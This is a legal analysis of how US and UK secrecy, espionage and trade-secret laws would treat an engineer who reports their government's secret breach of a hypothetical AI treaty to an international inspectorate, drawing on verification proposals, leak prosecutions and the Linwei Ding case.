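# Official secrets, espionage and treason laws and disclosure to international bodies

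## What secrecy, espionage and treason laws punish, and a test case

Most states make it a crime to disclose certain government information without permission, and a more serious crime to pass it to a foreign power. These rules are found in official secrets acts, espionage statutes and treason articles. Legislators wrote most of them with spies and enemy armies in mind, but some also cover international organisations. Russia's treason article forbids citizens to help foreign states or international organisations against Russia's security, and Australian law counts a public international organisation as a "foreign principal", its term for a forbidden recipient.

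That wording could matter for AI. Governments and researchers are discussing international agreements to supervise or limit the development of the most powerful AI systems. To be credible, such an agreement would probably need an inspectorate, an international body set up by treaty to check whether the parties comply. Suppose an engineer tells the inspectorate that the engineer's own government is cheating. The report would help enforce the treaty, but it may also be a serious crime at home, though how serious depends heavily on the country.

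### Leaks, espionage and treason

A leak offence punishes unauthorised disclosure and requires no link to a foreign state. In 2017 Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, sent a classified report on Russian election hacking to a news website. A court sentenced her to five years and three months in prison. Prosecutors charged her under the Espionage Act of 1917, although nobody alleged that she worked for a foreign government, so a statute's title is a poor guide to the kind of crime it punishes.

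Espionage means obtaining or passing protected information for a foreign state or another recipient named in the statute. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold the Soviet Union the names of Soviet citizens who were secretly working for the United States, and received a life sentence in 1994.

Treason is a breach of allegiance to one's own state, and as a rule only citizens and others who owe that allegiance can commit it. In some countries it need not involve secrets. In 2024 a Russian court sentenced Ksenia Karelina, a dual Russian and American citizen, to twelve years for treason because she had donated about $50 to a US charity that helps Ukraine.

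One act can fit more than one of these descriptions, and the choice of charge can matter more than the facts. In the United Kingdom, someone who leaks a document may face a maximum sentence of two years or life, depending largely on whether prosecutors can prove a link to a foreign power. Disclosure to an inspectorate is harder to classify than disclosure to a rival state or a newspaper. The inspectorate's members are states, probably including the accused government, and some of its inspectors may be citizens of that government's adversaries.

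### Five questions that decide a case

The law protects three categories of information. Classified information is information that an official has marked as restricted because its release could harm national security. A state secret is information that a country's law protects as secret, whether or not anyone has marked it. The US Espionage Act protects national defence information, a category that is older than the classification system and does not match it exactly. The lack of a classification marking is therefore weak evidence that a file is safe to send.

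Offences also differ in which recipients they cover. Some cover disclosure to anyone not officially entitled to the information, some cover disclosure to anyone abroad, and some require the recipient to be a foreign power or someone acting for one. The broadest type of law applies whether the recipient is a journalist, a hostile embassy or a treaty body in Vienna.

Prosecutors must also prove a state of mind, and people who report wrongdoing tend to overestimate the strength of their position on this point. Criminal law mostly separates motive from intent and knowledge. A person may act from conscience and still know that the information could damage the state or help a foreign one. Anybody who writes to an inspectorate expects other governments to learn of the findings and perhaps to impose sanctions, and would find it hard to deny this in court.

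Lawful authority is official permission that makes a disclosure legal. It normally comes from the government that owns the secret, which in a case of treaty cheating is the government that has reason to hide the violation. Legal systems differ on whether a treaty can itself provide that authority.

Under a public-interest defence, a court acquits a discloser if the value of the disclosure outweighs its harm. Canada offers this defence to certain officials under strict conditions, but the UK's Official Secrets Act 1989 does not include it. If the law has no such defence, the report's truth and importance may reduce the sentence without affecting the verdict.

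### Why an inspectorate would need insiders

The existing models are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and the inspectors of the Chemical Weapons Convention. In outline, states declare their sites and activities, inspectors compare the declarations with what they find, and the organisation reports discrepancies. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points out that the chemical weapons treaty lets inspectors interview the staff of a facility. It also lets parties request short-notice "challenge" inspections anywhere on another party's territory, though none has ever done so.

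An AI inspectorate would watch data centres and the specialised chips inside them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says it would have to check that declared computing was used as the state claims and that no large undeclared computing exists. Devices attached to known chips could help with declared sites, once engineers solve many open problems. But a state can hide a data centre underground, under water or inside a building that looks like something else, or it can spread training over many smaller sites. The paper therefore treats satellite images and inspections of suspect sites only as supplements, since a determined state could evade them.

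Research is even harder to detect. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power than eight H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip, provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. Testing the ideas at scale takes far more chips, which makes a project easier to detect, but by then it may be well advanced.

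People are harder to hide. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors listed in the papers on three prominent models and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. These counts exclude the people who build and maintain the data centres. Hiding a project also means that more people must know about it. Few companies know how to build under water, for example, so a state that wants to do it must let one of them into the secret.

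There are two good reasons not to rely too heavily on this. First, a government can confine a violation to a small group that it has vetted and keeps under surveillance. Second, the group may shrink anyway. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement enters into force. Baker and colleagues answer that managers, construction crews and maintenance staff would probably remain. That seems right, though they may know where a building is and not know what runs inside it.

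The usual alternative to an insider is a foreign intelligence service. According to Baker and colleagues, the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. An accused government can easily dismiss evidence from a rival's spies, and the agency that holds the evidence may not want to reveal how it got it. A document from inside the programme avoids, or at least reduces, both problems.

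### Proposals that count on whistleblowers

Several published plans for verifying AI agreements therefore give whistleblowers a formal role. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent "layers" of verification. Three are technical, and three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. In their proposed whistleblower programme, employees could confidentially see some of the claims their employer makes to the verifiers, meet the verifiers regularly in person, and report violations through a narrow, non-public channel. They consider the idea simple and ready to use but say its effectiveness is unclear. They note that a programme could run without the inspected state's consent, but that practices such as the regular meetings need its cooperation.

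*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a draft treaty to be led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. The treaty would also provide protection and asylum to people who report concealed chips, undeclared data centres or banned training. In the later paper, which catalogues 28 ways of verifying limits on research, Scher ranks whistleblowers first for finding covert projects. Scher's model is the US financial regulator's programme, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

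*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) gives some idea of how real informants would respond, though its sample is small. At least 87% of the whistleblowers appeared to act at least partly from moral motives, at least 90% worked for the organisation they reported, and 57–67% suffered retaliation. Only 13% sought anonymity, so if people who report AI violations behave similarly, a prosecutor will be able to identify most of them.

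Asylum protects an informant who has already left the country, but the report remains a crime at home, where relatives and colleagues may still live. Scher suggests extending asylum to the family, which would help with part of this problem. Rewards could make matters worse, because a prosecutor could use a payment from a foreign or international body as evidence that the informant worked for it. So these proposals depend on criminal laws that their drafters do not control, unless the treaty obliges the parties to change them.

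### Where AI agreements stand in December 2026

No AI inspectorate exists, and no treaty in force sets limits on frontier AI (the most capable models) that an inspectorate could check. The closest thing to a general AI treaty is the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention, which concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It lets parties exclude activities that protect national security, and it provides for a conference of the parties but no inspectors.

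Political support for something stronger grew during the autumn of 2026. In September a group of leaders asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards and enable verification. The President of Finland published their joint text as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the European Commission as supporters on 22 September. The United States, the United Kingdom and China had not signed, and Russia was not on the list.

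The Paris Call followed on 9 November. The text, which the Dutch government published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), carries the names of nine governments, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Policy makers commit to offer "secure and confidential channels" through which employees and others can raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of legal or professional retaliation. The Call is a political declaration and changes no criminal statute, although this pledge, taken at face value, is a promise not to prosecute. It also does not specify whether the channels may include recipients outside the informant's country. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call lacks enforcement power, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026).

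Two weeks later, at the close of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The UN already has a scientific panel on AI and a forum for governments, but their job is to supply evidence and a place to talk.

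The United States and China, whose participation matters most, have gone less far. Wu reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) that at their September summit they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the leaders parted without a formal AI agreement. Researchers from both countries are studying how verification between the two might work. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) write in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

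### The test case

Neither the treaty nor the inspectorate exists, so this section uses an invented case to work out the legal position. An engineer learns that their government, which has ratified the AI treaty, is secretly training a model above the agreed limit in an undeclared data centre. The engineer, a citizen of that state, sends accurate evidence to the inspectorate's headquarters in another country. The engineer has no permission, takes no money and tells nobody else.

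The legal result depends on who the engineer is and on what goes into the envelope, so the case has three variants.

- **Variant A.** An official, or a contractor with a security clearance, sends classified records, such as a marked memorandum that gives the site's location and purpose.
- **Variant B.** A company employee without a clearance sends training logs and chip inventories. The company treats them as confidential, but no official has classified them.
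- **Variant C.** Either of these people sends a tip without documents, for instance an address and a sentence about what happens there.

Secrecy laws most plainly cover variant A. Variant B depends largely on whether a state can treat ordinary business records as its own secrets, and trade secret law may apply even if it cannot. A tip is sometimes the safest choice, but a cleared official can disclose a classified fact from memory, and a treason law that punishes assistance can apply even if no document changes hands. Ratification makes the breach a wrong against the other parties to the treaty, but does not by itself permit the engineer to report it.

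### Principal statutes and maximum penalties

The penalties are the maximum for the gravest form of each offence.

| Country | Leak offence | Espionage | Treason |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Espionage Act, 18 U.S.C. § 793: 10 years | Espionage Act, 18 U.S.C. § 794: life, or death in narrow cases | 18 U.S.C. § 2381: death |
| United Kingdom | Official Secrets Act 1989: 2 years | National Security Act 2023, section 1: life | Treason Act 1351: life |
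| Russia | Criminal Code, article 283: 7 years | Criminal Code, article 276 (foreigners and stateless persons only): 20 years | Criminal Code, article 275: life |
| China | Criminal Law, article 398: 7 years | Criminal Law, articles 110 and 111: life, or death under article 113 | Criminal Law, article 102: life, or death under article 113 |

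## United States: disclosure to anyone not entitled to receive the information

The United States has no general law against disclosing classified information. *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (2017), a Congressional Research Service report, describes a patchwork of overlapping statutes. Which of them applies depends on what someone disclosed, to whom and with what intent. The most important one for the test case is section 793 of title 18, part of the Espionage Act. It covers delivery to anybody "not entitled to receive" the information, so prosecutors could apply it to disclosure to an international organisation even though it does not mention such bodies.

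### What prosecutors must prove under section 793

Subsection (d) of the U.S. Code's *Gathering, transmitting or losing defense information* covers disclosure by people who hold defense information lawfully, such as an official with a clearance. Subsection (e) covers disclosure by people who hold it without authority, such as an employee who got a file from a colleague. Both cover attempts, so someone who mails a document commits the crime even if the security services intercept it. Subsection (e) also covers someone who wilfully keeps a document as evidence and never sends it anywhere.

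The information must relate "to the national defense". The Act does not define the phrase, but the Supreme Court did in *Gorin v. United States* (1941). Hafis Salich, a civilian investigator for naval intelligence, had sold a Soviet citizen, Mihail Gorin, the contents of more than fifty reports, mostly about Japanese activities. The two men argued that the phrase was too vague unless it meant only the military places and objects that the Act lists. The Court disagreed, calling national defence a "generic concept of broad connotations" that covers the armed forces and "related activities of national preparedness". It left the jury to decide whether particular information qualifies. Information about a secret government project to train a frontier model would very likely qualify if the project were for the military or an intelligence agency, and quite possibly if it were for a civilian department.

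Later courts narrowed the category somewhat. In *United States v. Heine* (1945), an appeals court reversed the conviction of a man who had compiled reports on the American aircraft industry for Germany, because he had used only public sources. Since then, prosecutors have had to show that the government kept the information closely held and that its disclosure was at least "potentially damaging" to the United States or useful to a foreign government. Neither requirement depends on the information being marked classified. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts seem to defer to the executive on what belongs in the category.

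The "potentially damaging" test comes from *United States v. Morison* (1988), which is also the leading case on recipients. Samuel Loring Morison, a naval intelligence analyst, sent the magazine *Jane's Defence Weekly* three classified satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier under construction. He argued that Congress had written the Act for spies and that a magazine was not a foreign power. The appeals court upheld his conviction because section 793 contains no such limit. The statute does not define who is "entitled" to receive information, so the court turned to the executive branch's classification rules, which require a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and an official need to know. A foreign inspector has none of these, and so is not entitled to the information unless the government has approved its release.

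The disclosure must also be wilful, which means roughly that the person knew the law forbade it and went ahead, with or without malice. Wilfulness is easy to prove against officials with clearances, because they have signed papers that explain the law. It is harder to prove against a company employee who has signed no such papers.

If the material is "information" rather than a document or other physical item, the discloser must also have "reason to believe" that it could injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage. The distinction mattered in *United States v. Rosen* (2006). Steven Rosen and Keith Weissman, who lobbied for the pro-Israel group AIPAC, had allegedly received defence information in conversation and passed it to journalists and Israeli diplomats. Judge T. S. Ellis upheld the statute but ruled that, for information passed on in this way, prosecutors must prove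 a bad-faith purpose to harm the United States or help a foreign government. He did not require such a purpose for documents. On his reading, a person who knowingly breaks the law by giving classified documents to the press is guilty even if the person regards the act as patriotic. The government dropped the case in 2009.

*Rosen* would help an engineer who sends a tip without documents, but it is a trial court's ruling and does not bind other judges. In 2012 another judge of the same court declined to follow it in the case of John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer, and held that the government need only prove that the defendant had reason to believe the information was potentially damaging. If the defendant had access to classified information, the court could largely infer that reason from the information being classified. On this view, a cleared engineer who telephones the inspectorate with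 an address is not much safer than one who sends the memorandum.

### Whether a foreign inspector counts under section 794

Section 794, the provision for classic spying, requires a different state of mind from section 793. The discloser must intend, or have reason to believe, that the information "is to be used" to injure the United States or to help a foreign nation, whereas under section 793 it is enough that the information "could be" used that way. Section 794 also lists the recipients it covers: foreign governments, factions, parties and armed forces, and any "representative, officer, agent, employee, subject, or citizen thereof". It applies whether the information is delivered to them directly or indirectly.

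An inspectorate itself is not on this list, but its staff are citizens of its member states, so when a Brazilian or Korean inspector opens the envelope, a foreign citizen has received the information. Read literally, section 794 covers delivery to any foreigner, even a tourist. The defence would reply that the section's heading refers to aid to a "foreign government", so Congress must have thought of the citizen as a conduit to that government. It could add that international civil servants take no instructions from their home states. This second argument is a good answer to "representative", "agent" and "employee", but not to "citizen", which describes a person's nationality rather than their job. Addressing the report to an American on the staff would help a little, although that inspector would presumably show it to colleagues.

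No American court seems to have ruled on the delivery of information to an international inspector. The literal reading is stronger, but a judge might hesitate to impose a penalty meant for spies on that basis alone.

The advantage element would also be a problem for the engineer. Under *Gorin*, an advantage to any foreign nation is enough, even if the nation is friendly and the United States suffers no injury. Evidence of American cheating would give the other parties grounds for countermeasures and some knowledge of American capabilities. The engineer's best reply also comes from *Gorin*, where the Court rejected a vagueness challenge to the Act by reading its state-of-mind clause to require bad faith. Someone who wanted the United States to keep its word has a reasonable claim to have acted in good faith. But later courts have been reluctant to examine good faith, and a judge might find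 it sufficient that the engineer knew other governments would use the report.

Prosecutors would probably prefer section 793, which is easier to prove, and might use the threat of section 794 to obtain a guilty plea. Treason is not a realistic charge because the Constitution limits it to making war on the United States or adhering to its enemies, and an inspectorate to which the United States belongs could hardly count as an enemy.

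### Codes, government employees and nuclear data

Some narrower offences could also apply. Section 798 of title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to disclose classified information about codes or communications intelligence to any unauthorised person. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison, and prosecutors need not show that the discloser had reason to expect harm. The section could apply if the secret model were a codebreaking tool, or if the engineer's evidence included intercepted messages. It exempts information that a committee of Congress lawfully demands, but has no exemption for disclosure to international bodies.

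Section 783 of title 50 applies to government employees who give classified information to someone they have reason to believe is an agent or representative of a foreign government. It also carries up to ten years in prison. The Congressional Research Service's *Protection of National Security Information* notes that the section does not cover disclosure to, for example, an agent of an international terrorist organisation. By the same reasoning, it should not cover disclosure to a career official of a treaty body. It would cover disclosure to a national delegate on that body's governing board, so a government employee who writes to a friendly delegation instead of the secretariat may commit an additional crime.

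The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 protects Restricted Data, meaning information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of the special nuclear material that goes into them, and the use of that material to produce energy. Such data is secret from the moment someone creates it, even in a private laboratory, until officials release it. Passing it on with intent to help a foreign nation can bring a life sentence, and passing it on with reason to believe it will help one can bring ten years. No comparable category exists for AI. Training logs and chip inventories are not Restricted Data, though the output of a model that designs warheads might be.

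The statutes also differ on which rewards a convicted person forfeits, which matters because some proposals would pay AI whistleblowers. A person convicted under section 793 forfeits only money that came from a foreign government or a similar body. Under sections 783, 794 and 798, the person forfeits all proceeds of the offence, which would presumably include a payment from an inspectorate.

### Who may approve release to an international organisation

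Officials share classified information with international organisations, and this is legal when someone with the authority to do so approves it. Under section 783, the President or the head of the employee's agency can authorise a disclosure. Under section 798, only the President or the head of an agency that the President has assigned to communications intelligence can do so.

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, sets the general rules for releasing classified information. The agency that produced the information controls it, and other agencies may pass it to a foreign government only under a statute, the order and its directives or a presidential instruction, or with the originating agency's consent. For this purpose the order defines "foreign government" to include an international organisation of governments, so the same rules apply to release to an international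 inspectorate. The Espionage Act, however, contains no such definition.

A National Disclosure Policy, overseen by a committee of several departments, also governs the release of classified military information. Broadly, a release must serve American policy, bring the United States some benefit, and go to a recipient that will protect the information about as well as the United States does. The Director of National Intelligence sets the rules for disclosing intelligence. Under section 112 of the National Security Act of 1947, the United Nations and its affiliates may receive American intelligence only if the President certifies that procedures exist to protect sources and methods, or waives the requirement. An AI inspectorate attached to the UN would probably come under this rule.

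American officials have used such powers to inform inspectors about other countries. In 2005, for example, they briefed the IAEA on documents from a laptop that reportedly came from Iran's nuclear programme. None of these procedures lets an individual employee decide alone to disclose information, so an analyst who had sent the agency the same documents without approval would have committed a crime.

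### Why the engineer's reasons would not reach the jury

Section 793 makes no exception for disclosures in the public interest. Since motive is not an element of the crime, judges generally treat evidence about it as irrelevant at trial. Daniel Ellsberg gave the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War to newspapers. At his trial in 1973, his lawyer asked him why he had copied them, but the prosecution objected and the judge did not let him answer. The judge later dismissed the case because of government misconduct.

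More recent defendants have mostly pleaded guilty. Reality Winner, who leaked the report on Russian election hacking, said she had wanted the public to know the truth. She accepted a plea agreement, so no jury heard this explanation. Prosecutors called her sentence the longest a federal court had imposed for a leak to the media.

Daniel Hale, a former Air Force intelligence analyst, gave a reporter documents about American drone strikes, including their civilian victims. Before the trial date, prosecutors asked the court to exclude evidence of his good motives, arguing that a criminal trial was no place for a debate about drones. He pleaded guilty to one count under section 793(e). At his sentencing in 2021 he was able to explain himself, which he did in a long handwritten letter about the killings he had helped with. Prosecutors wanted a longer term than Winner's, but Judge Liam O'Grady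 imposed 45 months. He also told Hale that he could have spoken out about the deaths without taking documents. That remark is some encouragement for a person who sends only a tip, but a judge's comment at sentencing does not make it legal to disclose classified facts.

Edward Snowden, the contractor who revealed the National Security Agency's mass surveillance in 2013, faces charges of theft and of offences under sections 793(d) and 798. Prosecutors did not charge him under section 794, which covers classic spying, even though he had gone to Hong Kong and then Russia. His case suggests that even a very large leak by someone who has fled to a rival state may not lead to a charge under that section. In 2019 Snowden said he would return if he could argue to a jury that the disclosures served the public, but the government did not agree. This suggests that prosecutors will not give up the rule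 that a good motive is no defence, even to secure a famous defendant's return.

The government has several reasons for the rule. An employee usually sees only part of a programme and may misjudge the harm of a disclosure, which could, for example, expose a source the employee doesn't know exists. The President is responsible for protecting national security information, and a public-interest defence would let a jury overrule the President's judgement after the damage was done. To rebut the defence, prosecutors might have to reveal further secrets in court. Employees can also report wrongdoing to inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees, which have clearances and can investigate.

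The first reason is serious in an AI case, because records of a secret data centre may also reveal how to attack it or copy the model, and an engineer may not be the best judge of whether they do. The last reason is much weaker if the President has approved the violation, because an inspector general works inside the executive branch and can be dismissed by the President. Congress is a better option, especially if the administration has hidden the violation from it, but its committees may decide to keep the secret, and then the other parties to the treaty would never learn of the breach.

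### Attempts to change the law

Congress has come closer to widening these offences than to narrowing them. In 2000 it passed a bill that would have made almost any unauthorised disclosure of classified information a felony, but President Clinton vetoed it.

Proposals to narrow the law have not got that far. In 2020 Representative Tulsi Gabbard introduced the Protect Brave Whistleblowers Act, which would have required proof of intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and let defendants explain their purpose. Representative Rashida Tlaib offered an amendment with similar aims in 2022, but the House never voted on it. Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Ro Khanna introduced the Espionage Act Reform Act in 2020 and again in 2022. Its main purpose was to protect journalists and others who have never held a clearance, but it would also have made it easier to give classified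 information to any member of Congress and to certain regulators.

By December 2026 Congress had enacted none of these, and its 1950 division between subsections (d) and (e) remained in place. The Gabbard and Tlaib proposals would have helped the engineer most. The Wyden and Khanna bill might have protected an uncleared employee in some cases, but it would not have protected a cleared official who wrote to an inspectorate, because all its permitted recipients were American.

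### Company records and economic espionage

An employee who sends training logs may face a different accusation, theft of trade secrets. Section 1831 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Economic espionage*, punishes anyone who takes, copies or sends a trade secret without authorisation, intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government, "foreign instrumentality" or "foreign agent". The maximum penalty is fifteen years in prison and a fine of $5 million. Section 1832 covers ordinary trade secret theft, with a maximum of ten years in prison. It requires no foreign element, but the thief must intend an economic benefit for someone other than the owner, and must intend or know that the theft will harm the owner.

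According to the definitions that FindLaw reproduces, a foreign instrumentality is an entity "substantially owned, controlled, sponsored, commanded, managed, or dominated by a foreign government". An inspectorate with a hundred members fits this definition badly, because no single foreign government controls it and the United States helps to pay for it and run it. Prosecutors could point out that in federal statutes the singular normally includes the plural, so several governments acting together might count as "a foreign government". But the Justice Department's *18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Four* quotes legislative history under which the test is whether a foreign government directs the entity's activities in practice. A professional secretariat that plans its own inspections is probably not an instrumentality. A small inspectorate run only by the United States and China would be a closer case,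 because one foreign government would hold half the control.

"Foreign agent" includes an officer, employee, delegate or representative of a foreign government. A permanent member of the inspectorate's staff is none of these, but an inspector on loan from a national ministry may still be that ministry's employee.

Prosecutors could more simply ignore the inspectorate's status and argue that the report will benefit the governments that read it. In its guidance, the Justice Department reads "benefit" broadly, to include a "reputational, strategic, or tactical benefit". Proof that a rival is cheating looks like a strategic benefit to the other parties. The guidance also requires evidence of government sponsorship or "coordinated intelligence activity" when the beneficiary is not itself a government body, but that restriction would not help a defendant if the alleged beneficiary were a member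 state.

The prosecution of Linwei Ding tested how parts of this law apply to AI secrets. Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in 2019 to work on software for its supercomputing data centres. From May 2022 he copied internal documents into a notes application on his work laptop, converted them to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. He uploaded 1,255 documents totalling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. During this period he also worked with a young Chinese technology company, and he later founded his own, Zhisuan.

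Ding asked Judge Vince Chhabria to dismiss the espionage counts because no foreign government had sponsored the theft and he had not disclosed anything. The judge refused, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). He ruled that Section 1831 requires only intent or knowledge that the theft will benefit a foreign government, not sponsorship or disclosure. But he distinguished benefiting the Chinese state from benefiting China as a country, or Ding himself.

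In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges in a Justice Department statement. On 20 August Judge Chhabria acquitted him on all seven espionage counts but let the theft counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trial had produced no evidence that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that he meant to give the secrets to anyone in it. At most, the evidence suggested that by late 2023 he had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to a passage quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). He had finished uploading the files by then, and at a hearing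 in June the judge had doubted that a plan from the autumn could prove what Ding intended in the spring.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

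The engineer can take only limited comfort from the acquittal. Ding was acquitted because prosecutors could not connect his copying with a foreign government at the time he did it, whereas the engineer copies the logs in order to send them to a body made up of governments. The engineer can argue that section 1831 requires knowledge that the offence *will* benefit a foreign government, not just a suspicion that it could, and that the purpose of the report is compliance with a treaty the United States joined. A jury might well accept this. The Justice Department may also have become more cautious. In July 2026 it ended its case against the Chinese company Pangang after fifteen years, and the law firm Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* concluded that criminal court is often the hardest place to get a result against foreign competitors.

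Section 1832 is less of a danger to the engineer in the test case, although it is the section under which Ding was imprisoned. The engineer takes no money and gives no competitor an advantage, so the intended economic benefit that the section requires is missing. A reward from the inspectorate could meet that requirement.

The U.S. Code's *Exceptions to prohibitions* section gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It does not list international inspectorates. The employee could therefore lawfully give the logs to a lawyer for this purpose, which would be a sensible first step, but the immunity covers only trade secret law, not the Espionage Act. Export controls are a separate risk, since sending controlled technical data to a foreign national can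 be a crime regardless of who employs the recipient.

### Which AI information is now classified

Until recently, frontier AI was mostly a commercial matter, and companies decided what to keep secret. That began to change in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directed agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", with the director of the National Security Agency deciding which models qualify. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, subject to nondisclosure rules. The order states that it creates no mandatory licence.

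Much of the rest is not public. In early August the White House announced that the voluntary framework was finished but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, similar limits could easily apply to an inspectorate. Another presidential directive told national security agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres against foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*).

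The government's cyber tests are classified, and many of the detailed results probably are too. Nothing public suggests that the government has classified the weights, training logs or chip counts of commercial models as a group. Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that someone else produces for it. This excludes the logs of an ordinary commercial training run. Officials could classify a company's logs if the run was done under a secret government contract, although the order forbids them to do this in order to conceal violations of law. If they classified the logs only after the engineer had sent them, section 798 would not apply, because it covers only information that was restricted at the time of the disclosure. Section 793 does not depend on classification.

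### The engineer's position under American law

**Variant A** is almost certainly a crime under section 793(d). The memorandum concerns a secret state programme, the official knows the rules, and the inspectorate is not entitled to receive the memorandum unless the treaty changes that, which is uncertain in American law. Going by the sentences of Winner and Hale, the official might get about four to five years, perhaps more, since prosecutors would stress that the recipient was foreign. Section 794, read literally, also covers the disclosure and would raise the maximum sentence to life, but a charge under it seems unlikely unless the papers also exposed military plans or intelligence sources.

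**Variant B** is the hardest to predict. A court could find that unmarked logs from a hidden government project are national defence information, depending largely on whether the government itself guarded them. If it did, and the employee knew, a conviction under section 793 is quite possible. If the logs were merely a company's confidential files, the section 793 charge would be weak and the main threat would be an economic espionage charge. After the Ding ruling, prosecutors bringing that charge would need good evidence that the employee knew a foreign government would benefit.

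In **variant C**, the legal risk depends on the sender. A cleared official who discloses a classified location from memory has probably committed the same crime as in variant A. The *Rosen* ruling would be the official's best defence, but a judge might not follow it. An uncleared employee who sends an address and one sentence runs the smallest risk of anyone in the test case. Prosecutors would have to prove that the government closely held the location and that the employee knew it was illegal to reveal it. They might have little evidence of this if the employee had neither a clearance nor a signed nondisclosure agreement.

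## United Kingdom: one law for leaks, another for acting for a foreign power

Britain, unlike the United States, has separate statutes for leaks and for spying. The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for officials and contractors to disclose protected information without permission, whoever receives it. The National Security Act 2023 applies when someone obtains or discloses information and that conduct is linked to a foreign power, and its penalties are much heavier. A report to an inspectorate could fall under either Act.

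### What the Official Secrets Act 1989 covers

The 1989 Act applies mainly to Crown servants (ministers, civil servants, soldiers, police officers) and government contractors. Contractors include anyone whose job is to provide goods or services for a minister's purposes, such as a technician at a private data centre that trains a model for a ministry, whether or not the technician has a security clearance. The Secretary of State can also certify an agreement to which a foreign state or an international organisation is a party, which makes people who supply goods or services under it contractors too. An AI treaty certified this way could bring company staff under the Act, for instance those who install its monitoring devices.

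The Act protects information about the security and intelligence services, defence, international relations, and crime, including material from authorised interception. Protection depends on what the information concerns, and no classification marking is required. Defence includes research into military equipment. International relations include a state's relations with an international organisation, so a memorandum on how to hide a data centre from an inspectorate qualifies. The training logs of a civilian project concern chips and software, so they may fall outside all the categories if neither the armed forces nor an intelligence agency is involved.

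For most people, a disclosure is criminal only if it is damaging. A disclosure about defence or international relations counts as damaging if it would be likely to endanger British interests abroad or seriously obstruct the government in promoting them. Proof that Britain is breaking a treaty would probably meet this test, since the other parties could be expected to retaliate.

Prosecutions sometimes fail because prosecutors cannot prove damage. In January 2008 they dropped the case against Derek Pasquill, a Foreign Office official who had leaked papers on secret CIA flights and on contacts with Islamist groups, after internal documents showed that his colleagues doubted the leaks had done harm. A defendant who had no reason to expect damage also has a defence. The Act's wording puts the burden of proof on the defendant, but in 2007 the Court of Appeal held that prosecutors must disprove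 the defence once the defendant raises it. That ruling came in the case of David Keogh, a Cabinet Office communications officer who had leaked a record of talks between Tony Blair and George W. Bush and was still jailed for six months.

A stricter rule applies to the staff of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. They commit an offence by disclosing anything about security or intelligence that they learned through their work, even if the disclosure does no harm. The rule also applies to outsiders whom a minister has notified in writing because their work is connected with those services. It covers false statements presented as real disclosures. If the secret model belongs to GCHQ, an engineer on its staff could not use the defence that telling the inspectorate did no damage.

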